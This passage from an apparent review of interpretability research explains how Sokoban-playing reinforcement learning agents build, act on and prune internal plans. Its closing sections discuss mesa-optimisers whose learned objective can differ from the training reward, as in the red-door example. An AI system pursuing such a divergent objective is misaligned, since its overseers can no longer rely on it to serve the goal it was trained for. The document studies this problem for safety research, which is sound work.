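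*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DRC network and released a collection of levels that later studies use. The collection has 900,000 ordinary training levels and two harder sets. A level entered the medium set only if a small trained network failed it ten times, and the hard set only if a stronger network did. Like the filtered chess puzzles, the harder sets therefore over-represent positions where quick judgement fails.

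### A memory laid out like the board

The DRC's layers are *ConvLSTMs*, recurrent layers that keep their memory in a grid with the same layout as the board. In the versions that later researchers analysed, each layer's main memory, the *cell state*, holds 32 numbers per square. A layer updates each square using the memory of that square and its immediate neighbours, the current board, and a short summary of the whole grid.

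A DRC(3,3) has three layers and runs through them three times before each action. Each run is a *tick*. If f stands for one run, i for the encoded board and s for the memory, the memory after time step t is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

The memory carries over to the next time step, so the network can continue a computation it started several moves earlier. After the last tick, an output block reads the whole grid and gives a probability for each action and an estimate v of the reward still to come.

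Nothing in this design generates or compares sequences of actions, and training doesn't ask for it either. The agent plays, and after each action the training algorithm works out g, the reward that followed, with later rewards counting for less. It then changes the policy in the direction

(g − v) × ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the change in the network's weights that raises this probability fastest. An action that turned out better than the estimate becomes more likely, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely. A push that blocks the corridor still earns its point, but the 10 points for finishing never arrive, so over many games its probability should fall. The agent gets no explanation of what went wrong. It gets even less information per position than a distilled chess network.

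### Behaviour that looks like planning

Guez and colleagues looked for three behaviours they would expect of a planner: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. They chose not to define planning by an agent's inner workings.

DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen ordinary levels after a billion steps of training. A large feed-forward network solved 96%, and three agents with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. When Guez and colleagues restricted training to 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3)'s solve rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes instead of the four used in training.

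Trained agents were forced to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to test whether they could use extra time. These *thinking steps* give the network more ticks of computation on an unchanged board. DRC networks then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network whose memory had no grid layout did not improve.

Guez and colleagues also trained the same networks to imitate an expert agent. On small training sets, the larger and smaller DRC matched the expert about equally well, but the larger one matched it better on new levels. This is direct evidence that two imitators can fit their training labels similarly well and still act differently elsewhere, as the trainee dispatchers might.

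The behavioural results do not establish the mechanism behind them. Extra time might help because the network's memory starts blank and needs a few updates to reach its usual kind of state. An agent with many good rules of thumb might also cope well with new levels. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly, and their behavioural approach implies that it should not. That is reasonable if only solve rates matter, but for the safety checks it also matters whether an agent avoids a ruinous push by working out the consequences or by recognising a familiar shape.

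### Reading the plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined the internals of a DRC(3,3) agent that solved 97.3% of unseen levels. By their definition, a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The definition of a plan by Taufeeque and colleagues covers the first and third conditions. The second condition matters most for a safety check and is the hardest to test.

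Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan as information about individual squares, and defined two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, or "never" if it won't step there again.
- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or "never".

For example, if the agent is going to push a box three squares to the right, the box's current square and the next two have the label "right" for the second concept. Squares that no box will leave have the label "never". The labels depend on what the agent does later, so Bush and colleagues could assign them only after it had played the level to the end.

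For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the 32 numbers stored for a single square. The probe gives each of the five possible labels k a score, w_k · g, where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of learned weights, and predicts the label with the highest score. The probe has only 160 weights and doesn't receive the numbers for any other square, so it can hardly compute a route by itself.

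Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the *F1 score*, which for a given label is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the fraction of the probe's predictions of a label that are correct, and recall is the fraction of squares with that label that the probe finds. A perfect probe scores 1. The table gives the range of scores across the four directions, using the second layer for boxes and the third for the agent's path. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

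| Concept | What the probe reads | F1 from the agent's memory | F1 from the raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box push direction | One square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box push direction | A 3-by-3 patch | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Agent approach direction | One square | 0.80–0.84 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | A 3-by-3 patch | 0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

The one-square baseline would do badly in any case, because a single square of the raw board shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box or a target. The 3-by-3 baseline is a fairer comparison, and it still scores less than half as much as the probe on the agent's memory. Giving the memory probe a larger patch raises its score only slightly, so the agent seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Neither baseline tests how much a probe could read from an untrained copy of the network, a control that the chess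 studies included.

Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions often contained mistakes, more in the agent's path than in the boxes' paths, but later steps almost always corrected them.

The agent's plan is more like a map of where things will move than a list of its next actions, such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than their baseline.

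Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on their own DRC(3,3), which they had trained for about eight times as long. Their probes read all three layers at once. On the hard levels, the box probe had an F1 score of 0.86 and the agent probe 0.72. The box probe also predicted more than 90% of the box moves 50 steps ahead, but this figure ignores predicted moves that never happened. F1 is a better measure of the whole plan because it counts both those errors and missed moves.

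### What extra time does to the plan

If the agent uses thinking steps to plan, the decoded plan should improve while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues made the agent take five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, at the start of each of 1,000 levels and decoded the plan after each tick. The plan's F1 score rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts and in every layer.

They also built levels like the corridor example, in 80 versions for each of four corridor lengths. An agent that considers only the near box will push it onto the target and block the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded path grew backwards from the far box during the thinking steps. When the path reached the corridor entrance, the plan for the near box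 changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way.

When a network's squares exchange information mostly with their neighbours, information from the far end of a long corridor takes longer to arrive, however the network uses it. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of search. The decoded paths are stronger evidence because they show a route to the far box forming before the agent gives up the tempting push.

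Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. This is a net gain, since the agent solved 6.9% of the levels only with the extra steps and 2.2% only without them. With more than 16 thinking steps, the solve rate fell slightly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a later study of the same kind of network, attributes the same 4.7-point gain to ten repeats of the first board.

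The levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. When the agent could solve a level only with six thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing early pushes that look good but ruin the level. Agents can also gain time by walking in circles before they push anything, which Taufeeque and colleagues call "pacing".

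### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether the agent acts on the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe's weights for a label point in the direction in the agent's memory that stands for that label, so adding them to the memory of a square should write the label there:

g′ = g + w_k

Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short option. At every step, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short option, and they wrote an arrow on the first square of the long option until the agent had followed it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long option.

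In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of the levels about the agent's path and 80.6% of those about box routes. In the first two layers, it worked in 90% to 95% of the path levels but only 56% to 73% of the box levels. Random vectors of similar size, used as a control, succeeded in 27.8% of the path levels and 4.1% of the box levels when added to the third layer.

The success rates of the controls for the path levels had a standard deviation of almost 38 percentage points across the five random vectors, so some vectors must have diverted the agent fairly often. Disturbing the memory along the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The box result in the third layer is therefore more convincing than the path result, although its success rate is lower.

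Bush and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on the rejection of bad actions. They made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent solved without thinking steps. At the corridor entrance, they added an arrow for the agent's own path, as if it were going to walk through to the far box, and left the plan for the near box unchanged. This was highly successful in the second layer, where it led the agent to push the near box aside and solve the level. The information that the agent would need the square later was enough to stop it from making the bad push it would otherwise have made.

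Here a represented future made an attractive but ruinous action less likely, a result with no equivalent in the chess studies. The arrow marked the square as part of another path, and the agent dropped the push because it conflicted with that path, not because the arrow marked the push as bad. Writing the near box's new direction into the second layer worked no better than writing random vectors, but in the third layer it worked much better than the arrow for the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects such conflicts in or just after the second layer and changes the box routes in the third.

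All of these levels were hand-made and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues tested interventions on about 24,000 cases from the hard levels. Adding the full set of weights can disturb the memory more than necessary, so they used the smallest change that raises a label's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · p) × p / ‖p‖²

Here h is the memory and p is the probe's weights for the label. They also set the scores of the competing labels to zero. The *causal effect* is the share of cases in which the agent's action changed to match the label. They reported an average over the three directions that the box or agent was not already going to take. They also reported a best case, which counts a success if any of the three worked. The best case allows for the agent's tendency to resist directions that would trap a box.

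| What the probe predicts | Average causal effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The box results broadly agree with those of Bush and colleagues. The results for the agent's path differ widely, at 98.8% in one study and 7.1% in the other, probably in large part because the levels and methods differed. In the levels that Bush and colleagues built, the path was the only thing left to decide, and they blocked the entire short path at every step. On a hard level, the agent's path depends largely on which box it is going to push, so changing one arrow doesn't remove the reason for the path. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar pattern in small levels of their own. When there was one box and two equally good paths, changing the path arrows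 on the first step determined which path the agent took. In more open levels, the path arrows had less influence, and the box arrows guided the agent better.

The researchers also found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering. It therefore keeps revising the plan as it goes, rather than just carrying out whatever its memory contains.

The network's output block works only for boards of the original size, so in another test Taufeeque and colleagues removed it and chose actions from a simple combination of probe readings, without retraining the rest of the network. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions, including one of 13 by 17 squares. The success rate on these difficult levels was low, but the test shows that the layers with the grid memory do much of the planning and that the output block mostly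 converts the result into actions.

The arrows also appear during training around the time the agent starts to benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million. The copies with more readable plans also solved more additional levels when given time to think. Most of an agent's abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is much weaker evidence than the interventions.

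### Does the agent compare plans?

Both teams agree that the agent has a plan and acts on it, but they disagree about how it forms the plan. Bush and colleagues say the process resembles *parallelised bidirectional search*. In their drawings, some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two meet, and several routes grow in the same tick. Taufeeque and colleagues count a process as search only if it compares several plans by value, and they conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

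Part of the disagreement is about words. The routes that grow in parallel mostly belong to different boxes, so they are parts of one plan rather than rival plans. Two routes growing towards each other likewise build a single path. The agent could do all this without ever comparing two complete alternatives.

The evidence for evaluation comes from examples of plans that changed. In one, the agent planned to push a box down into a corridor, which would have cut it off from another box, but a few ticks later replaced this plan with a longer route. In others, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a planned route after the first step, and in all five levels they show, the agent found a way around it. These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so they don't show how often the agent corrects a bad plan.

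When Bush and colleagues instead removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the agent switched to it in only three of the five examples. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished. If it compared routes by value, it should have taken the shorter one every time. It behaved much like an agent that only changes a route when the route is broken.

If paths grow from both ends at a similar speed, the shortest one will tend to connect first, so the agent's usual preference for short routes doesn't require comparing them either.

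Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the values that a search would need. A probe on a layer's entire memory explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the agent's estimate of future reward. They think the probe was probably counting the squares the agent was going to step on, which nearly determines the reward. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79% of the variation, and nothing in their readings looked like separate values for separate plans.

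The researchers also compared the agent with A\*, a standard search algorithm. If the agent searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* examines more positions, but they found no clear relation between the two. The agent could still be searching with different rules of thumb, which is one reason for their low confidence.

One rare failure fits their view. In a level where two boxes were near the same target, the agent put one box on the target, took it off to make room for the other, and repeated this indefinitely. Comparing the outcomes of whole plans should have shown that neither version of this plan could finish the level.

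The probes may have missed rival plans, though. They give each square a single label, so if the agent represented two routes for the same box, starting in different directions, the drawing would show only the stronger one at that box's square. A better test would use levels with two good routes for one box and check whether the agent's memory represents both at once. Researchers could then block the far end of one route and see whether the representation of the other grew stronger before the agent moved, much as Cruz did with two lines of play in chess.

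For the safety checks, whether the agent compares plans matters less than whether it rejects bad ones. An agent can rule out a route that ends in a trap by detecting the trap, without comparing the route's value with another's. So even if Taufeeque and colleagues are right, the agent may still have learned a form of rejection, and the corridor experiments suggest that it has. In those experiments, it rejects plans that fail to earn the reward. Neither study gave the agent a rule that it had to follow even when breaking it would earn more reward.

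### Other agents

The findings extend to Sokoban agents with different designs. Bush and colleagues tested a DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, and a DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick. The DRC(1,9) was a weaker player. It solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and five thinking steps gave it only 0.8% more of the medium ones. Its plans could still be decoded well with probes, and the interventions still worked, though less reliably for boxes. The DRC(9,1) gained 5.3% from thinking steps. Its plans for boxes were clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8. Changing them had more effect in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to where the network uses the information.

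The smallest network, DRC(1,1), has a shorter planning horizon. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe scored 0.72 on it and did worse on distant moves. Thinking steps improved its plan but didn't enable it to solve levels with longer solutions, whereas they did for DRC(3,3).

Both teams also tested a *ResNet*, a feed-forward network with no memory between steps. It is the Sokoban agent most like Leela, because it has to find its move in a single pass. In Bush and colleagues' 24-block version, the box routes became more readable up to about the tenth block and the agent's own path up to about the sixteenth, as if the network planned the box routes first and its own path second. Changing the plan worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were less accurate there than in later blocks. In two of four example levels, the network had a complete plan by the tenth block, and in the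 other two it failed to find one. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe scored 0.85 on their own ResNet, close to its score on DRC(3,3). As expected, the ResNet's plan didn't improve over successive moves, because the network has to compute it afresh each time. A network can evidently build a long plan without recurrence, though Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet solved only 59.4% of the medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3).

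*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probes for the agent's moves to another family of recurrent Sokoban networks. The shallower network did less planning within each update than the deeper one, but its plan caught up over the following moves, and the two solved nearly the same share of levels. As with thinking steps, performance seems to depend on the total computation before the first irreversible push.

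Evidence from outside Sokoban is much more limited. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) examined model-free agents that forage for food in an open arena. Linear probes could read an agent's position at other times from its memory, and improved as training went on, but they did no better than chance at reading distances measured from the agent. The authors take the first result as a sign of planning. This is weaker evidence than showing that changing an agent's plan changes its behaviour, because a future position is partly predictable from the present one and the agent's habits. A theoretical study, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows how to recover a predictive model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, but having such a model isn't the same as using it to plan.

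Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on *Mini PacMan*, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes for their original concept found little sign that the agent represented its path for the rest of the game. Probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, though with fairly low scores, and the direction of travel was hard to decode from single squares. The team calls these results very preliminary. Because they settled on the 16-step window by experimenting after the first attempt had failed, the success needs confirming on another agent.

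The drawings suggest that the agent plans towards a nearby goal, such as a power pill, and changes large parts of its route as the ghosts move. A full-length plan would be little use in a game that changes this quickly. Mini PacMan would also be a good place to study how agents reject paths, since a path full of food may lead straight to a ghost. Bush and colleagues' probes recorded only where the agent was going to walk, so they can't show whether it had considered and rejected such a path.

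## How the Sokoban network builds plans and rejects bad ones

Probes showed that the Sokoban agent has a plan and acts on it, but not how the network produces the plan or drops a bad one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search* (retitled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* in a revised version), looked for the procedure in the weights of the DRC(3,3) network from the 2024 probe study. They found that the network grows routes from the boxes and from the targets at the same time. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal spreads back along it and weakens it.

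### Channels that store moves

Each of the network's three layers passes on a *hidden state*, a grid with 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is the grid formed by one of these 32 numbers across all squares, so the network has 96 channels, each the shape of the board. The researchers inspected all of them by hand and found that 59 store parts of the plan. In these *path channels*, a strong activation on a square stands for a future move from that square. For example, three strong activations side by side in a box-right channel mean that the agent will push a box right three times.

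Twenty of the path channels track boxes moving in one direction, 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the agent's next action, eight mostly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. Until the first box has passed, its short-term channel suppresses the short-term channel for the second box's direction, and the second move stays in a long-term channel. After the first push, the suppression ends and the second move enters its short-term channel.

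To test whether the plan depends on these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps. They replaced the group's activations with those the network computes when it starts from a blank memory and is given only the previous board. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

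They then edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent take a different action, and counted a success if any of the alternative actions worked:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, pooled over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
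| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels are the last stage before the output, so we can learn little about planning from their high scores. The channels for the agent's path score lower because the test included situations where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't. Editing the channels directly works much better than using the probes for changing the agent's path, but only slightly better for changing the boxes' paths. The paper's explanation is that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

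### Growing a route from both ends

A *kernel* is a small table of weights that determines how the activation on one square affects the squares around it in the next computation. The kernels applied to the board start short segments of a route at the agent, the boxes and the targets. *Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these segments. If a box-right channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates the next square to the right, where the box would go. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, where the box would have to come from. Other kernels add turns, for instance by starting a box-down segment where a box-right segment ends. Their weights are much smaller than those of the forward and backward kernels, so routes tend to continue in straight lines.

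Extension stops when a segment reaches a target or an obstacle. At a wall, the activation also changes sign, which is possible because of the way each layer updates its memory:

c′ = f × c + i × j

h = o × tanh(c′)

Here c is the old cell state, c′ the new one and h the hidden state. The other letters are *gates*, which the layer computes from the board and from nearby activations. The gates f and j lie between 0 and 1, and i and o between −1 and 1. Where a route meets a wall, o can become strongly negative, which makes the hidden state negative as well. (Some channels mark a planned move with a negative number. The description here reverses their signs, so that a planned move is always positive.)

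The kernels that spread positive activation along a route also spread negative activation. From a dead end, negative activation therefore spreads backward, weakening the route one square at a time until it reaches a junction, where a different route can take over.

On each square, the short-term channels for different directions also inhibit one another, so the strongest one suppresses the rest. The researchers call this the *winner-takes-all* mechanism. Long-term channels don't take part in it, so it doesn't suppress moves the agent is saving for later.

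### A small level by hand

The level below and its numbers are invented, and the rules are much simpler than the network's.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | box | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | wall | wall |
| **3** | floor | floor | target |

The player can stand above row 1 and to the left of column a, and there are walls below row 3 and to the right of column c. Pushing the box down twice and then right twice solves the level. If the player instead pushes it right along row 1, the first push does no harm, but the second puts the box in c1, a corner with walls below and to the right, and the level is lost.

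Suppose the box starts a rightward segment of strength 2 and a downward segment of strength 1. The target starts a segment of strength 2 on b3, where one push to the right would finish the level. In each round, every signal travels one square further along its route, and the signals on a square add up. When a route hits a wall, the wall adds a signal of −3, which travels back along the route in the same way.

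| Round | a1 right | b1 right | c1 right | a1 down | a2 down | a3 right | b3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At first, pushing right from a1 scores 2 and pushing down scores 1. In round 2, the segments from the box and the target overlap, while the route along row 1 hits the wall beyond c1. In round 3, the target's signal reaches the box and raises the score for pushing down to 3, so winner-takes-all would begin to suppress the push to the right. In round 4, the wall's signal arrives and lowers the score for pushing right to −1.

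An agent that had to act after round 2 would push the wrong way. The real network runs through its three layers three times before each action, which is more than enough for a level this small. Larger levels might need more passes, and providing them is one way that thinking steps could prevent mistakes.

### Removing the wall's signal

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of pruning on a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backwards from the target went up a passage, turned and hit a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall and weakened the route, and the network found another from an earlier junction. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network kept the first route and planned to push the box through the wall.

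They repeated the test on 512 levels, at moments when a planned move lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square in the same channel had turned negative. Forcing that neighbour to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activation in short-term channels, such as winner-takes-all. Because every case tested already had a negative neighbour, the figures don't show how often the network rejects moves this way.

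To test the winner-takes-all mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes from one box to its target, one going down first and the other going right first. Both routes initially appeared in the network's channels with similar strength, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. They also found the mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting weights, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

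The probe studies had found no sign that the network holds two rival plans for the same box at once, but this experiment indicates that it can hold both and keep the stronger. Whether the network evaluates plans depends partly on what that strength measures, which is a separate question.

The account of the algorithm doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

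### Moves the agent can't undo

The network can drop a planned route that hits a wall before anything moves, but actually pushing a box into a corner without a target makes the level unsolvable. The pruning described above could prevent this simple mistake by itself, since such a corner is a dead end for every route that enters it. It is harder to explain how the network avoids pushes that make the level unsolvable only because of another box, because it seems to plan for each box separately. Taufeeque and colleagues mention "deadlock prevention heuristics" in the short-term channels, but don't describe how they work. The other evidence that the agent avoids pushes that make the level unsolvable comes mostly from its behaviour.

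Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-case score because the agent seemed to resist edits that would create a simple deadlock. For example, it avoided pushing a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave the wall to reach its target.

The gap between the best-case score of 82.5% and the average of 49.3% is not by itself evidence that the agent avoids deadlocks, because if each of the three directions worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in about 87% of cases. Separate success rates for harmless and ruinous directions would be much more informative. The researchers also point out that they edited only one square. The rest of the network's memory still contained the old plan, and the contradiction may have made the network malfunction.

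The agent's pacing in circles before it pushes anything is better documented. It costs reward, because every step has a penalty. The researchers recorded 13,702 such cycles on the medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They tested in several ways whether the agent gains planning time by pacing:

- They compared steps inside cycles with steps at the same point in other levels. On the hard levels, the F1 score of the decoded box plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them, so it improved 60% faster.
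- Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the agent was about to begin a cycle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more.
- They trained new agents that could also choose to stand still, at a lower penalty than moving. The cheaper standing still was, the more often it replaced walking in circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

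The second and third results are the most convincing, because they show that time alone can replace the walking. The 60% figure is weaker evidence, because plans at the start of a cycle had an F1 score of only 51%, compared with 68% for the matched steps, and so had more room to improve. A probe for whether the agent was pacing had an F1 score of only 31%, so the agent may have no explicit signal for "wait until the plan is ready" and may just wander while no push is strong enough to be chosen.

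Pacing doesn't always give the agent enough time to plan. In one of the levels it could solve only with thinking steps, the agent without them first pushed one box a square to the right. Then, while bringing a second box to its target, it blocked a third box from reaching its target. With six thinking steps, it put the second box on its target first and left room for the others.

These results indicate that the agent often delays or avoids ruinous pushes, and that its success depends on how far the plan has developed. This fits the worked example, in which the bad push is the leading option until the signals from the wall and the target arrive. A safety check that had to approve each push before the agent made it would not fail this way, though it might still be slow.

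### A check or a low value?

The three tests described earlier check whether a rejection holds no matter how large the action's apparent gain, whether it responds when the action's consequences change, and whether it holds outside the training data.

The network's pruning responds to consequences. Whether the network keeps a push depends on what lies further along the route, and removing the wall's signal restores a rejected route. The agent also found ways around the walls that Bush and colleagues added. But an accurate value estimate would produce the same behavior.

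No one has tested whether a sufficiently attractive push can overcome the rejection, but the mechanism suggests that it could. Targets and obstacles act through the same channels with opposite signs, and their contributions are added together, whereas a separate check would reject a bad push at any strength. In the worked example, raising the box's rightward signal from 2 to 7 would leave the rightward push with a strength of 4 after the wall's signal arrived. That would be stronger than the downward push, so the box would end up in the corner.

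The network's gates complicate this argument. Because the update multiplies i by j, a value of j close to zero blocks new content almost completely, however strong it is. The network uses j this way to delay a second box's move until the first box has passed. A gate like this could also block ruinous pushes outright. But the gate's value depends on a sum of signals, so a strong enough signal of the opposite sign could reopen it. A researcher could test for this kind of block by gradually increasing the activation of a route that ends in a trap. If the network chose the push once the activation passed some level, the rejection would be part of the value signal. If it never did, even at activations well above those in normal play, the rejection would be closer to a check.

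On boards of 40 by 40 squares, which are outside the training data, activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, so the network fails to complete routes. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, which let routes grow further and solved some of these levels. When they multiplied the kernels by 1.4, the plan for one level got stuck in a loop, and the network couldn't back out to explore other routes. This looks like a loss of the ability to reject bad routes, but activations elsewhere on the board also became chaotic, so the damage wasn't specific to rejection.

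The simplest reading is that pruning is the negative half of a single value signal. But the evidence comes from routes that hit walls, and the heuristics against deadlocks may work differently. Some of them may lie in the 21 unlabeled channels. Sokoban also has no rule that the agent could gain by breaking. Pushing a box into a wall achieves nothing and trapping a box loses reward, so training gave the network no reason to distinguish forbidden moves from low-value ones.

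### Is the agent a mesa-optimiser?

If the network has its own value signal, that signal might differ from the reward it was trained on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the usual terms for this problem. It defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective that it represents explicitly. The definition depends on how the system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

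Training is an optimiser too, because it searches for network weights that score well. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimiser*. The *base objective* is what training rewards, and the *mesa-objective* is what the network's own search pursues. The two can match throughout training and differ later. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things instead if every door in training is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

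They also warn that safety properties of the training process may not transfer to the mesa-optimiser. The similar worry about distillation is that a planner's safety properties may not transfer to its imitator.

Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban network shows that mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. The network builds candidate routes, strengthens or weakens them, and selects the strongest. They compare the path activations to a *Q function*, which estimates how good each action is in each situation. They also report that this learned value differs from the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, but a route's strength in the path channels doesn't reflect its length.

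The agent usually prefers short routes because they connect first, not because it assigns them a higher value. The researchers showed this on a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The agent would normally choose the shorter one. The researchers started the network with both routes drawn in its memory, each with two squares missing. The longer route reached the target with a higher activation, and the agent took it. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the agent took the shorter one. The researchers call this mismatch between how the agent chooses routes and what the reward favors benign.

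The result is weaker evidence about the agent's goal than it may appear. Breadth-first search explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. It finds a shortest route without comparing lengths, because it reaches the target by that route first. A designer who wanted short routes could reasonably choose this algorithm. The Sokoban network may likewise have built the per-step penalty into its procedure instead of representing it as a number. If so, the objective its behaviour serves would match the reward on ordinary levels and differ from it only when someone edits the network's memory.

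A stronger reason for doubt is that the definition requires an explicit objective. The path channels give a strength to each move on each square, but no one has found a number that scores a complete plan. The preference for targets and against walls seems to lie in the kernels that spread the activation. The level with two rival routes shows that the network can hold more than one plan, which weakens part of the case that Taufeeque and colleagues made against search in 2024. But it doesn't show that the network predicts how each plan would turn out.

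Whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser therefore depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Unlike a bottle cap, it generates alternatives and selects among them, but its objective is explicit only in a loose sense. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective. For the safety checks, the label matters less than what the agent bases its selection on. So far, researchers have found only signals about routes, targets and obstacles, and none that would make the agent give up a rewarding plan because of a rule.

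### Dead ends in a smaller network

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a simpler planner and explained more of its behaviour. Their six-layer transformer, with 1.2 million parameters, receives a shuffled list of the connections in a 16-node tree, a start at the root and a goal at the tip of a branch. It has to name the nodes on the path between them, one at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of new ones.

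Like the Sokoban network, it works backwards from the goal. The first layer gathers the two ends of each connection in one place, and each later layer climbs one level up the tree, so the network can trace at most five connections. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the head only passes on that node, the replacement should make no difference. For paths of up to five connections, the network performed nearly as well after the replacement.

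On longer paths, the network traces several partial routes in parallel and joins them where they overlap, much as Sokoban segments grow from both ends. It stores these routes at input positions it doesn't need for anything else. Replacing the contents of those positions did no harm on paths of up to four connections and very little at five, but considerable harm on longer ones.

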